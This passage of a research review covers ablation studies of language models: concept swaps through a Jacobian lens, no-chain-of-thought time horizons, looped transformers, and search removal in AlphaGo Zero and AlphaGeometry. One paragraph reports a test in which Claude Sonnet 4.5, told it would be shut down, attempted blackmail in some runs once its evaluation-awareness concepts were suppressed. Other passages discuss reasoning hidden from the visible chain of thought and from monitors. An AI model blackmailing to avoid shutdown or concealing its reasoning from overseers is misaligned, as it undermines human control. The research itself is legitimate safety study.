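On 50 two-hop questions, a swap of this kind made the model give the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's larger model, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the concept swap worked only by inserting a new answer, because the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth. The separation may be less clean in other models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's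 request, mentions some prompts on the open model Qwen3.6-27B where the two swaps were about equally effective.

These experiments used directions taken from the lens. For a fairer comparison, the researchers found a direction for each hidden concept by another method. They averaged the stream over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split this direction into a J-space part, which held only about 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. The table shows the results of swapping each part on 90 two-hop prompts.

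| What was swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the original concept's J-space values as they were in a normal run. Otherwise, later layers can apparently recompute the new concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space, which would explain most of the 28%. So the model's answers to these questions depend mostly on a small part of the representation, and the much larger remainder has very little effect without it. The swap still failed in 39% of trials, perhaps because the lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

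One swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But the standard swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words. It worked best on countries and poorly on number words, which were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that the lens misses.

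### Naming a language and writing in it

The next test used information that the model needs for several tasks. Sonnet 4.5 read a short passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" at the token positions of the question about the passage. Asked to name the language, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello.

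When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it, even though the swap had made the J-space match the French sentence. This pattern held across eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so a concept's appearance there does not show that the model is using it.

This comparison is cleaner than most in this field because the tasks all depend on the same fact and the intervention is the same size each time. However, the swap affected only the question, so the model could still use its attention heads to draw on the Spanish text while continuing the passage. The result shows only that fluent continuation does not depend on the word "Spanish" in the J-space at the swapped positions. It may still depend on the J-space in other ways.

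A second experiment used the number of characters in a line of text, which models track so they can break lines at a regular width. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently has the count in some form throughout and brings it into the J-space when a question requires it.

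### Removing the ten strongest concepts

A swap changes one concept, which the researcher has to choose in advance. To test the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues projected the ten most strongly active lens vectors at every token position out of the stream. They spared the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, because removing those could make the model fail only because it lacked the word it was about to output. They tried light, medium and heavy versions, which affected different ranges of layers, and removed random directions over the medium range as a control.

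The intact model answered nearly all of the two-hop questions correctly, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The ablation spared likely words, usually including the answer itself, so the model presumably failed because it had lost the hidden concept.

On ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less. When it did change them, the model had often inferred something from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space, the model continued fluently with something plausible but generic.

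The researchers then ran fourteen tasks and compared the scores with those of the intact Sonnet 4.5 and the intact Haiku 4.5.

- Five tasks stayed at or near the normal score even under heavy ablation. They were MMLU, picking the odd one out, classifying the sentiment of a text, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, and extracting an answer from a passage.
- Seven fell well below Haiku 4.5: multi-hop questions, analogies, trivia questions, summaries, translation, sonnets, and decoding a Caesar cipher, in which every letter is shifted along the alphabet.
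- The remaining two were versions of GSM8K. The model did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

The ablation did not make Sonnet 4.5 weaker in general, since its scores on the first group hardly changed. But this is only a single dissociation, because the study does not describe a removal that ruins classification and leaves two-hop reasoning intact.

The random control is also weak because, unless it is scaled up to match, it usually changes the stream less than removing the lens vectors does. In a stream of 5,000 numbers, ten random directions hold on average 0.2% of the squared length, while the ten strongest lens vectors will usually hold a good deal more. The language swap avoids this problem, which is a reason to give it more weight than the battery despite its small size.

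The answer format may also matter. Most of the tasks the model could still do require a label or an option, while the tasks it failed require it to produce its own answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve the J-space, yet the TriviaQA score fell below Haiku's while the MMLU score held up. Pruning studies found a similar gap between recalling a fact and recognising it among options. Running the same trivia questions in both formats would show how much of the pattern comes from the format.

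Sparing the likely next tokens could widen this gap, because it protects a single-letter answer but may not protect a rhyme planned for the end of a line in a sonnet, which is not yet among the likely next tokens. Sonnet 4.5 does plan rhymes ahead. When the researchers replaced its planned rhyme "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", changing the word before the rhyme too. Some of the loss on sonnets, summaries and translations may therefore come from disrupting the model's planning of what to write, which is not quite what most people mean by reasoning.

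In the GSM8K test, writing out the solution protected the model, whereas deleting layers had made long written solutions especially fragile. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a written step replaces something the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space, where intermediate results of a sum can appear one after another at successive layers. Deleting a layer damages the writing of every step, but removing the J-space mainly damages what the model has to carry from one unwritten step to the next.

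### How selective the removal is

The ablation stops being selective when too much is removed. In related experiments, it made models' descriptions of experiences flatter and more mechanical, but removing more than ten directions or extending the removal to later layers tended to make the answers incoherent. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before any other change was visible. The right amount of ablation for one model can evidently be too much for another, and a researcher who tried only a large amount would conclude that language itself depends on the J-space.

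Layers also differ in what they use a concept for. In one task, the model had to either name a concept or avoid naming it. Removing the concept's lens vector from the earlier layers of the J-space made the model worse at avoiding the word but did not impair naming, which depended on the later layers. A score averaged over many tasks would hide this difference, because removing the same concept can make the model fail to say a word or fail to avoid it, depending on the layer.

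Removing a narrower set of concepts changed a decision. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the lens while it reads. After the researchers removed the vectors for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The experiment doesn't show whether the model lost its recognition that the scenario was staged or was only stopped from writing the word "fake" in its reasoning, where the word would have influenced what it wrote next.

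None of these experiments removes a component of the network, as Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that compares the J-space with their own theory of the brain. Their global neuronal workspace theory holds that specialised processes share information through a common channel, and it predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections. The J-space instead consists of directions across ordinary units that also carry other content. A surgeon could in principle damage the brain's workspace by cutting tissue, but the units in Claude that represent "spider" also represent grammar and punctuation, so removing units would disrupt much more than removing directions.

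A few attention heads seem to specialise in moving J-space content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues identified these heads from their weights and zeroed the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the lens's 25 highest-ranked words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when random heads from the same layers were removed. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. In another test, the researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to the stream while the model read a question asking whether it detected an inserted thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with the heads intact, but in only 9% without them. These heads are a physical part of the model, and removing them has some effects that resemble those of suppressing the J-space, but the study did not report how their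 removal affects two-hop reasoning.

Dehaene and Naccache agree with the main interpretation of the ablation, that routine abilities survive and flexible reasoning suffers. They also describe a preliminary test with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. Removing the J-space impaired the model when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. This would fit the idea that the J-space holds information until the model needs it, but also the simpler explanation that longer gaps are harder.

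Another doubt is that the lens picks out directions by their average effect on what the model will say, so a large effect from removing them partly reflects how they were chosen. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects remain strong and consistent as they spread through the network, but takes no position on whether such directions form a workspace. That selection method doesn't account for the language test, where the same swap completely changed some answers but did not affect other tasks.

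### Tests on open models

Anthropic ran the fourteen tasks on its own models, whose weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat that experiment exactly. But the company released code for the lens, which works on open models. Wang and Reid (2026) used the lens on three of them in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. The other two run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B passes the text through its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times in their tests.

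The swaps worked about as well on Qwen as on Claude. Replacing a concept changed Qwen's answer to match in 42% of 192 trials, compared with Anthropic's 40% for Claude. On two-hop questions, the figures were 52% for Qwen and 54–70% for Claude. Two other results did not carry over. Qwen never reported a concept that the researchers had inserted, and asking a model to bring a concept to mind did not make it visible in the lens for any of the three models.

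For the language test, Wang and Reid's score measures whether the language's name becomes readable when the question requires it. In Qwen, the difference was as large as possible. In Sonnet 4.5, the name had been readable even when the task didn't require it, and the tasks differed in whether the swap had any effect. The two models may therefore handle the language differently, and Wang and Reid's score does not confirm that a model can misname a language and still write in it.

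They also ran ablations, counting how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

| Directions removed | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the concept in the question | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| One, for an unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One, for the answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| Ten that best describe the stream | 64% | 14% (second pass only) | 4% |
| Ten for random words | 97% | at least 87% | at least 87% |

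The effect depends on which directions are removed, as it did in Claude. But Qwen kept almost two-thirds of its answers without its ten main directions, while Sonnet 4.5 answered almost no two-hop questions correctly after heavy ablation. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because Wang and Reid used a different rule for choosing the directions and removed them only from layers 24 to 48. Either Qwen relies less on these directions, or the lens captures less of what Qwen relies on.

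Huginn's loss is probably less dramatic than it looks, because removing only the answer's direction eliminated every correct answer. If the ten directions included that one, the result provides little evidence about intermediate reasoning steps. Ouro's result has the same problem to a lesser degree.

The looped models provide more information about recovery. When the researchers removed one concept during Ouro's second pass only, all 42 answers stayed correct because the later passes recomputed the concept from the text. This is a form of self-repair, in which later parts of a network partly compensate for a removal. Self-repair failed when ten directions were removed, and only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. In Huginn, removing ten directions near the end was as damaging as removing them throughout, but removing them slightly earlier left 27 of 28 answers correct. Huginn receives the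 original input again at every repetition and can apparently rebuild what it has lost. An ablation that has no effect may therefore have removed something the model needs, but too early or too narrowly for the loss to last.

Wang and Reid also argue that the lens cannot detect a concept the model is storing but not currently using, since such a concept has no effect on the output for the lens to measure. If they are right, an ablation guided by the lens would leave these concepts in place, and the J-space may be only the active part of a larger store.

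Other replications have mostly repeated the readings and the swaps. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extended the method to models that process images. In 40 cases, the model was shown a country's flag and asked a question about that country's capital. Altering the model's internal concept of the country could change the final answer, and altering the concept of the capital as well gave more reliable control. Neuronpedia (2026), a site for inspecting model internals, shows "spider" in the lens while a Qwen model answers the question about webs without any written reasoning. *JLence* rebuilds the lens from scratch for small Qwen and Gemma models on a single laptop. None of these appears to repeat the fourteen-task ablation, so the evidence about which abilities survive without the J-space still comes mainly from Claude.

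## Switching off written reasoning

With its J-space removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed better when it could write out its steps. Switching off written reasoning is the easiest ablation in this field, because anyone with access to a model can do it by changing a setting or adding an instruction, without modifying the network.

### Why writing adds depth

A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer can use only the output of earlier layers, so in a model with 64 layers, a chain of dependent operations can run through at most 64 layers in a single pass. Attention does not lengthen the chain, because although a head in layer 30 can read the output of layer 29 at earlier tokens, the first layers at a new token cannot read the output of the last layers at the previous one.

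Writing out its reasoning lets a model run a longer chain of computation than its layers allow in a single pass. The last layer's output is turned into a token, which enters the first layer at the next position. If a 64-layer model writes 100 tokens before its answer, the longest chain runs through about 6,400 layers. But each token carries little information back to the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers.

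Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) named this limit "opaque serial depth" in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Longer serial reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought, where people can read it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes the idea measurable, because Redwood wants AI companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow.

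### Results from complexity theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much the number of written steps matters. They treat a transformer as a function f that reads a text and returns the next token, and they apply it repeatedly:

$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x)\cdot f(f^k(x))$$

The dot means appending the new token to the text. The table shows how the class of solvable problems grows with the number of written steps allowed for an input of n tokens.

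| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | A problem still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Tracking five shuffled cups |
| About log n | At most the problems in L | Finding a route through one-way streets |
| About n | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive ones | Probably some context-free languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Anything outside P |

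TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows. L contains those that can be solved with memory that grows logarithmically with input length, and P contains those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limits in the first two rows depend on standard conjectures that these classes differ.

Tracking shuffled cups shows why the number of steps matters. Someone swaps pairs of cups n times, and the model must give their final order. A transformer that answers at once cannot do this for arbitrarily long sequences. If it writes down the current order after each swap, every step is easy because it needs only the previous order and the next swap. For 1,000 swaps, a logarithmic number of steps would be about ten, and Merrill and Sabharwal did not identify any concrete problem where a logarithmic number would help.

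Their general result on what written steps can achieve is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

In words, whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in t(n) steps, some transformer can do with t(n) written tokens. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine. The difficult part is memory, since the transformer has to find the last step at which the machine wrote to a particular cell. Attention computes averages, so a cell number x turns up at position i as the fraction x/i, and the same cell looks different from different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore convert each number into a vector of length one:

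$$\phi(x,y) = \frac{(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y)}{\|(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y)\|}$$

The vector for (x/i, 1/i) is the same for every i, and two such vectors have a product of exactly 1 only if their cell numbers match. Cells 3 and 2, for example, give 0.99. This small gap is enough for the proof, which assumes idealised attention that always picks the highest score. A real attention head would have to learn to magnify the gap.

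The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. It also concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it does not determine whether a particular model can do a particular three-step sum. The exact complexity classes also depend on modelling choices. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, reports that some transformers with a logarithmic number of written steps stay within TC⁰, and within an even smaller class if their numbers have constant precision. The main conclusion depends less on these choices. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a separate result for finite precision, in which written steps let a constant-depth model solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

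### One sum, silent and written

A large model can carry out three successive operations without writing out the steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49 without writing anything else. They read its layers with the Jacobian lens, numbering depth from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last.

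None of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the first third of the network. All three then rose together in the lens's ranking before separating at around layer 71 in the order needed for the sum. 21 reached the top first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. When the researchers replaced internal values at different depths, the depths that affected each stage of the calculation matched those shown by the lens.

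The joint rise suggests that the model starts working on 42 before it finishes 21. But 21 reaches the top first, at layer 71, and 42 follows at about layer 79, which does look like serial computation. At that rate, the network would run out of layers after one or two more operations. This is only a rough guide, because the model might start earlier on a longer sum.

A model that writes "4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49" doesn't have to fit all three steps into a single pass through its layers. When it multiplies, 21 is already a token in the text, available from the first layer, so the model can use the whole network for the multiplication. But any mistake also becomes a token, and the steps after it build on the wrong number.

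### Thinking modes and effort settings

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before the reply. Switching it off removes less reasoning than it seems to, because the model can still write steps in the reply itself or, sometimes, in a tool call. With thinking disabled on a set of hard mathematics problems, Opus 4.5 repeatedly wrote its reasoning as long comments in a Python tool, with code that printed something trivial.

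Song and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with and without its thinking mode on GSM8K while deleting its layers one at a time. Deleting middle and deep layers hurt both versions, but they report that the model held up better with thinking on. This is slightly surprising, since longer solutions give a damaged model more chances to go wrong. Perhaps on problems this short, the chance to notice a mistake outweighs that risk. The prompt contained eight examples and the model wrote out its answers in both conditions, so turning thinking off reduced the amount of writing but didn't eliminate it.

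Frontier models now often have effort settings, which shorten the reasoning instead of removing it. Suppose a model scores 46 at high effort and 42 at low effort on an index that averages several benchmarks. That is a loss of about 9%, but it could come from a large loss on a few tasks and none on the rest. The figure would also be a poor estimate of what the model would lose with no written reasoning, because it presumably still reasons in writing at low effort.

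Evidence from 2025 suggests that a reasoning model can skip its thinking phase and still compete with the full version when both have the same token limit. This is evidence against the idea that the thinking phase is special. It is much weaker evidence against the value of written steps, because a model that skips the phase still writes a solution and can use its tokens to work through the steps there.

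### The longest problems solved in silence

A stricter test forbids all intermediate writing. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* gave models easy mathematics problems, required immediate answers, and estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times for a typical entrant in the AIME competition, so the unit of measurement is rather imprecise.

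*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applied the approach to OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, on 37 benchmarks. Astra was instructed to give its final answer as the first token. With effort set to low, it complied essentially every time and used no reasoning tokens.

| Task | Correct without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| Look-ups in which each answer leads to the next | 100% |
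| GSM1k (grade-school word problems) | 97% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual patterns) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 15% |

There were no matching runs with reasoning switched on, so the size of each loss is unknown. For the tasks at the top, it can be at most a few points, because Astra was already close to perfect without it. In Sudoku and KenKen, which are among the tasks at the bottom, each number restricts the others. People usually solve such grids by trying a value, following its consequences and going back if it fails, but a model can't go back in a single pass. Crosswords fit this explanation less well, because a solver also has to know the words.

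Turning these scores into one horizon proved difficult. The method fits a logistic curve to success rates, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}$$

Here p(t) is the chance of solving a problem that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and s sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the best fit was h = 2.5 hours and s = 0.28. That curve implies Astra would solve about 37% of 16-hour problems without written reasoning, which is hard to believe. The benchmarks contain too few long problems to determine the curve reliably.

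The post therefore adds ten imaginary benchmarks with problems that take 2 to 96 hours, and assumes Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowers the horizon to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour, and the implied success rate on 16-hour problems to about 10%. The post's overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

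One commenter objected that the assumption was producing the answer, which was largely true. With one imaginary benchmark of 32-hour problems instead of ten, the median estimate is 1.6 hours. The 80% horizon depends far less on this choice. It is between 1.0 and 1.8 minutes in all four versions of the fit, although the intervals around those values range from a few seconds to about five minutes. So without written reasoning, Astra can fairly reliably answer questions that take a person about a minute, but the length of the questions it can answer half the time is much less certain.

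Human time is also a poor guide to which questions are hard. When benchmarks are measured separately, the horizon is about 15 seconds for KenKen and about 24 minutes for competition mathematics. The median across the 16 benchmarks with a usable horizon of their own is only two to three minutes.

### Adding one link at a time

Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a small experiment that shows more clearly where silent reasoning fails. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that link several facts, and ran each one at least 20 times on both Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had to answer immediately, and neither used any reasoning tokens.

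One group of questions starts from a city. The model has to find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element whose atomic number equals that count. The questions differ only in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
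| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last steps are identical in every version, so the models' difficulty must come from the extra links or the longer wording. With 50 attempts each, the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall from 100% to 20% is unlikely to be. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five links when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Neither model decoded any message in a cipher when given one worked example.

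The study is informal, and Subramani warns that his count of the links may be off by one. But he made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers, as it might have done with published mathematics problems.

Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without an error in the benchmark suite, but often failed when it needed about five facts. The likely reason is that the information is stored in different places. If the look-up benchmark supplies its entries in the prompt, attention can fetch them at almost any layer. Facts about airports and rivers are in the weights, and if the layers that hold a fact come before the layer that determines it is needed, the model can't retrieve it in that pass. Nobody has tested this explanation on Astra, whose weights are not public.

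### Whether the words do the work

Written steps give the model more positions at which to compute, and they carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. Filler tokens separate these effects by adding positions without supplying intermediate results. In further runs for *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to N, which were unrelated to the question, and Astra still had to answer immediately.

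The score on competition mathematics was 77% without filler. Ten filler numbers raised it by about 2 percentage points, 100 by 9.5, and 500 by 12.4, while 1,000 gave no further gain. On GPQA Diamond, 500 numbers added about 4 points. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, however, ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points, and longer filler lowered it by less.

The filler numbers contain no reasoning, so at least some of the benefit of written steps on mathematics does not depend on their content. In an ordinary transformer, filler allows more parallel computation but adds no serial depth, because nothing the last layers compute at one number reaches the first layers at the next. A model could use the extra positions to try several approaches at once or to repeat a calculation.

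A long string of numbers might instead help by making the prompt look like a test that calls for careful answers. In an informal check on Opus 4.5, which also does better with filler, changing the stated purpose of the numbers made almost no difference. This favours the computational explanation, at least for that model.

Models can compute one thing while writing another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence accurately, and nothing in the visible text hinted at the calculation. Readers of a chain of thought therefore cannot assume that it contains everything the model is working out.

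Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, tried the opposite of filler. They kept the transfer of intermediate results and removed the sentences. Their method adds a few extra positions after the prompt, called carriers, which never produce text. After each cycle of computation it describes the carriers' contents as a table A of coefficients on words in the J-space, and then feeds this table back into an earlier layer:

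$$A_t = \Phi\big(F(B + \Psi(A_{t-1}))\big)$$

B is what the carriers hold at the earlier layer before any feedback. Ψ turns the previous coefficients back into vectors, F is the layers between the two points, and Φ extracts the new coefficients. On the three-step sum, the table might hold 0.8 on "21" and 0.1 on "twenty" after the first cycle, then mostly "42" after the second. The state is partly readable because each coefficient belongs to a word, but it contains no grammar and can hold several tokens at once.

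Wu and colleagues compared this with written chains of thought and with methods that pass on the model's whole internal state. The version with a trained interface scored highest on their tests of mathematics, science, code and path-finding. If that holds up, a model needs something to carry a result from one step to the next, but it doesn't need full sentences. The result doesn't show that ordinary models can do without their sentences, because those models have no other route from their last layers back to their first.

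### Models that repeat their layers

Looped models, which repeat some or all of their layers, have such a route built in. In Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, two layers run once, a core of four layers runs r times, and two final layers run once. The total depth is

$$\text{depth} = 4 + 4r$$

With 16 repetitions the model runs 68 layers, and with four it runs 20. The user can choose the number of repetitions, r, at run time because training used varying numbers. This choice roughly controls how much unwritten reasoning the model does. Lowering r is an unusually clean ablation because the weights stay the same and training included shorter runs, whereas removing a layer from an ordinary transformer creates a condition that never occurred in its training.

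Ouro, the other looped model that Wang and Reid studied, always runs its 48 layers four times, but it was trained so that the state after every loop can be read as a prediction. They therefore compared the predictions after each of the first three loops with the final ones. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical, was 1.7 after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The most likely token matched the final choice at 92% of positions at most.

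Stopping the model one layer before the end produced a divergence of 0.8 and agreement of only 71%. This was far more damage than stopping after three loops caused, even though it skipped only one layer application instead of 48. The damage depended on whether the model had been trained to stop at that point, rather than on how much computation was missing. Some of the harm from deleting layers in ordinary models may likewise come from interrupting the computation in ways the later layers weren't trained to handle.

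Agreement on ordinary text is a weak measure of reasoning, though, because most tokens are easy to predict. The 8% of tokens that change might be interchangeable words or the results of sums. A more useful experiment would vary the number of loops and plot scores on problems with two, three, four and five links. If loops do serial work, scores should drop first on the problems with more links as the number of loops decreases.

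The question has become pressing because of OpenAI's Astra model. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the publication The Information first reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the report was causing undue alarm and that the company had limited the looping. Pachocki also said that OpenAI's current models, including Astra, have a computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

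*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* contrasts that statement with the results of another test without reasoning tokens, in which Astra's 50% horizon was roughly four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. The post concludes that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is not a good proxy for what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. As the title suggests, the limit could fail if the early loops at a new token can read what the later loops stored for previous tokens. The chain of unwritten steps could then grow with the length of the text, as it does in written reasoning, and even filler tokens would add serial depth.

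Subramani suspects the looping too. A second run through the same layers would give the model another chance to retrieve a fact it had only just identified as necessary, and each loop would pass its whole internal state to the next instead of a single token. That would explain Astra's lead on chains of facts even if its total depth had hardly increased.

But a larger or better-trained model might also do more with each layer. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation without suppressing the written chain of thought, and that making a model bigger would do the same. A horizon seven times as long also does not require seven times the depth, because the horizon is measured in human minutes, not serial steps. Running Astra with fewer loops on Subramani's questions would help separate these explanations, but only OpenAI can do this.

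## Removing search, solvers and supporting software

Some AI systems do much of their reasoning in a separate program, such as a search algorithm or a theorem prover, that runs alongside a neural network. Such a program is easy to remove because its developers know exactly where it begins and ends, but its contribution is harder to measure because training may have adapted the network to it.

### A Go program without its search

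AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) presented as a program that taught itself Go, consists of a network and a tree search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to look ahead. It plays out many possible continuations, and at each point picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + U, \qquad U \propto \frac{P}{1+N}$$

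Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is how often the search has already tried it. If two moves have the same Q, an untried move with P = 0.2 beats a move with P = 0.4 the search has tried three times, because 0.4/(1 + 3) is only 0.1. The more often the search tries a move, the more likely the program is to play it.

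Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the search from their Go program and had it play the move its network rated most probable. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, fell from 5,185 to 3,055. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, by the usual Elo formula.

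The network was still a strong player without search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with search running on 176 graphics processors.

The network owed much of this strength to the search. During training, the search chose every move, and the network learned to predict its choices by minimising

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\|\theta\|^2$$

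where p and v are the network's move probabilities and its estimate of the winner, π contains the search's move probabilities, and z is the actual result. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Switching off the search after training leaves in place everything the network learned from it, so the rating of 3,055 doesn't show how well the network would play if it had never had a search to learn from.

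The search depends on the network to identify promising moves and judge positions, so the 2,130 points don't measure the search's separate contribution to the program's strength either. In another test, Silver and colleagues kept the search and changed the network's design, and two such changes added roughly 600 points each.

### A geometry solver without its language model

In AlphaGeometry, a solver derives everything it can from the premises of a geometry problem, using fixed geometric rules and algebra. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests an extra point to add to the diagram, and the solver runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model adds the midpoint of the third side, which gives the solver two matching triangles to compare.

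Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, tested several combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Solver with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Solver with rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same, with points from human-written rules of thumb | 18 |
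| The same, with AlphaGeometry's own language model | 25 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |

AlphaGeometry solved 11 fewer problems without its language model. It solved 7 fewer when human-written rules replaced the language model, and 10 fewer when GPT-4, a much larger general model, replaced it. The measured contribution of a part depends on what replaces it, as with zero and replacement ablation inside a network. It also depends on how difficult the problems are. On a broader set of 231 problems, many of them textbook exercises, the version with human-written rules solved 92.2% and AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%.

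The evidence about removing the solver is weaker. GPT-4's proofs were full of errors, but they are poor evidence of how AlphaGeometry's own model would perform without the solver, because that model has 151 million parameters and a much narrower task. Trinh and colleagues first trained it on complete proofs, then trained it further to suggest points. Without the training on complete proofs, the system solved 21 problems, so the model seems to make better suggestions when it has learned what the solver can prove with them.

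The number of suggestions matters too. The full system kept up to 512 candidate sequences of constructions at a time. When limited to 8, it also solved 21 problems.

The system also depends on people, who translated the problems into a formal language before either program ran. That language could express only 75% of the Olympiad's non-combinatorial geometry problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the language, which let the successor system attempt more of these problems.

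### Cicero without its plan

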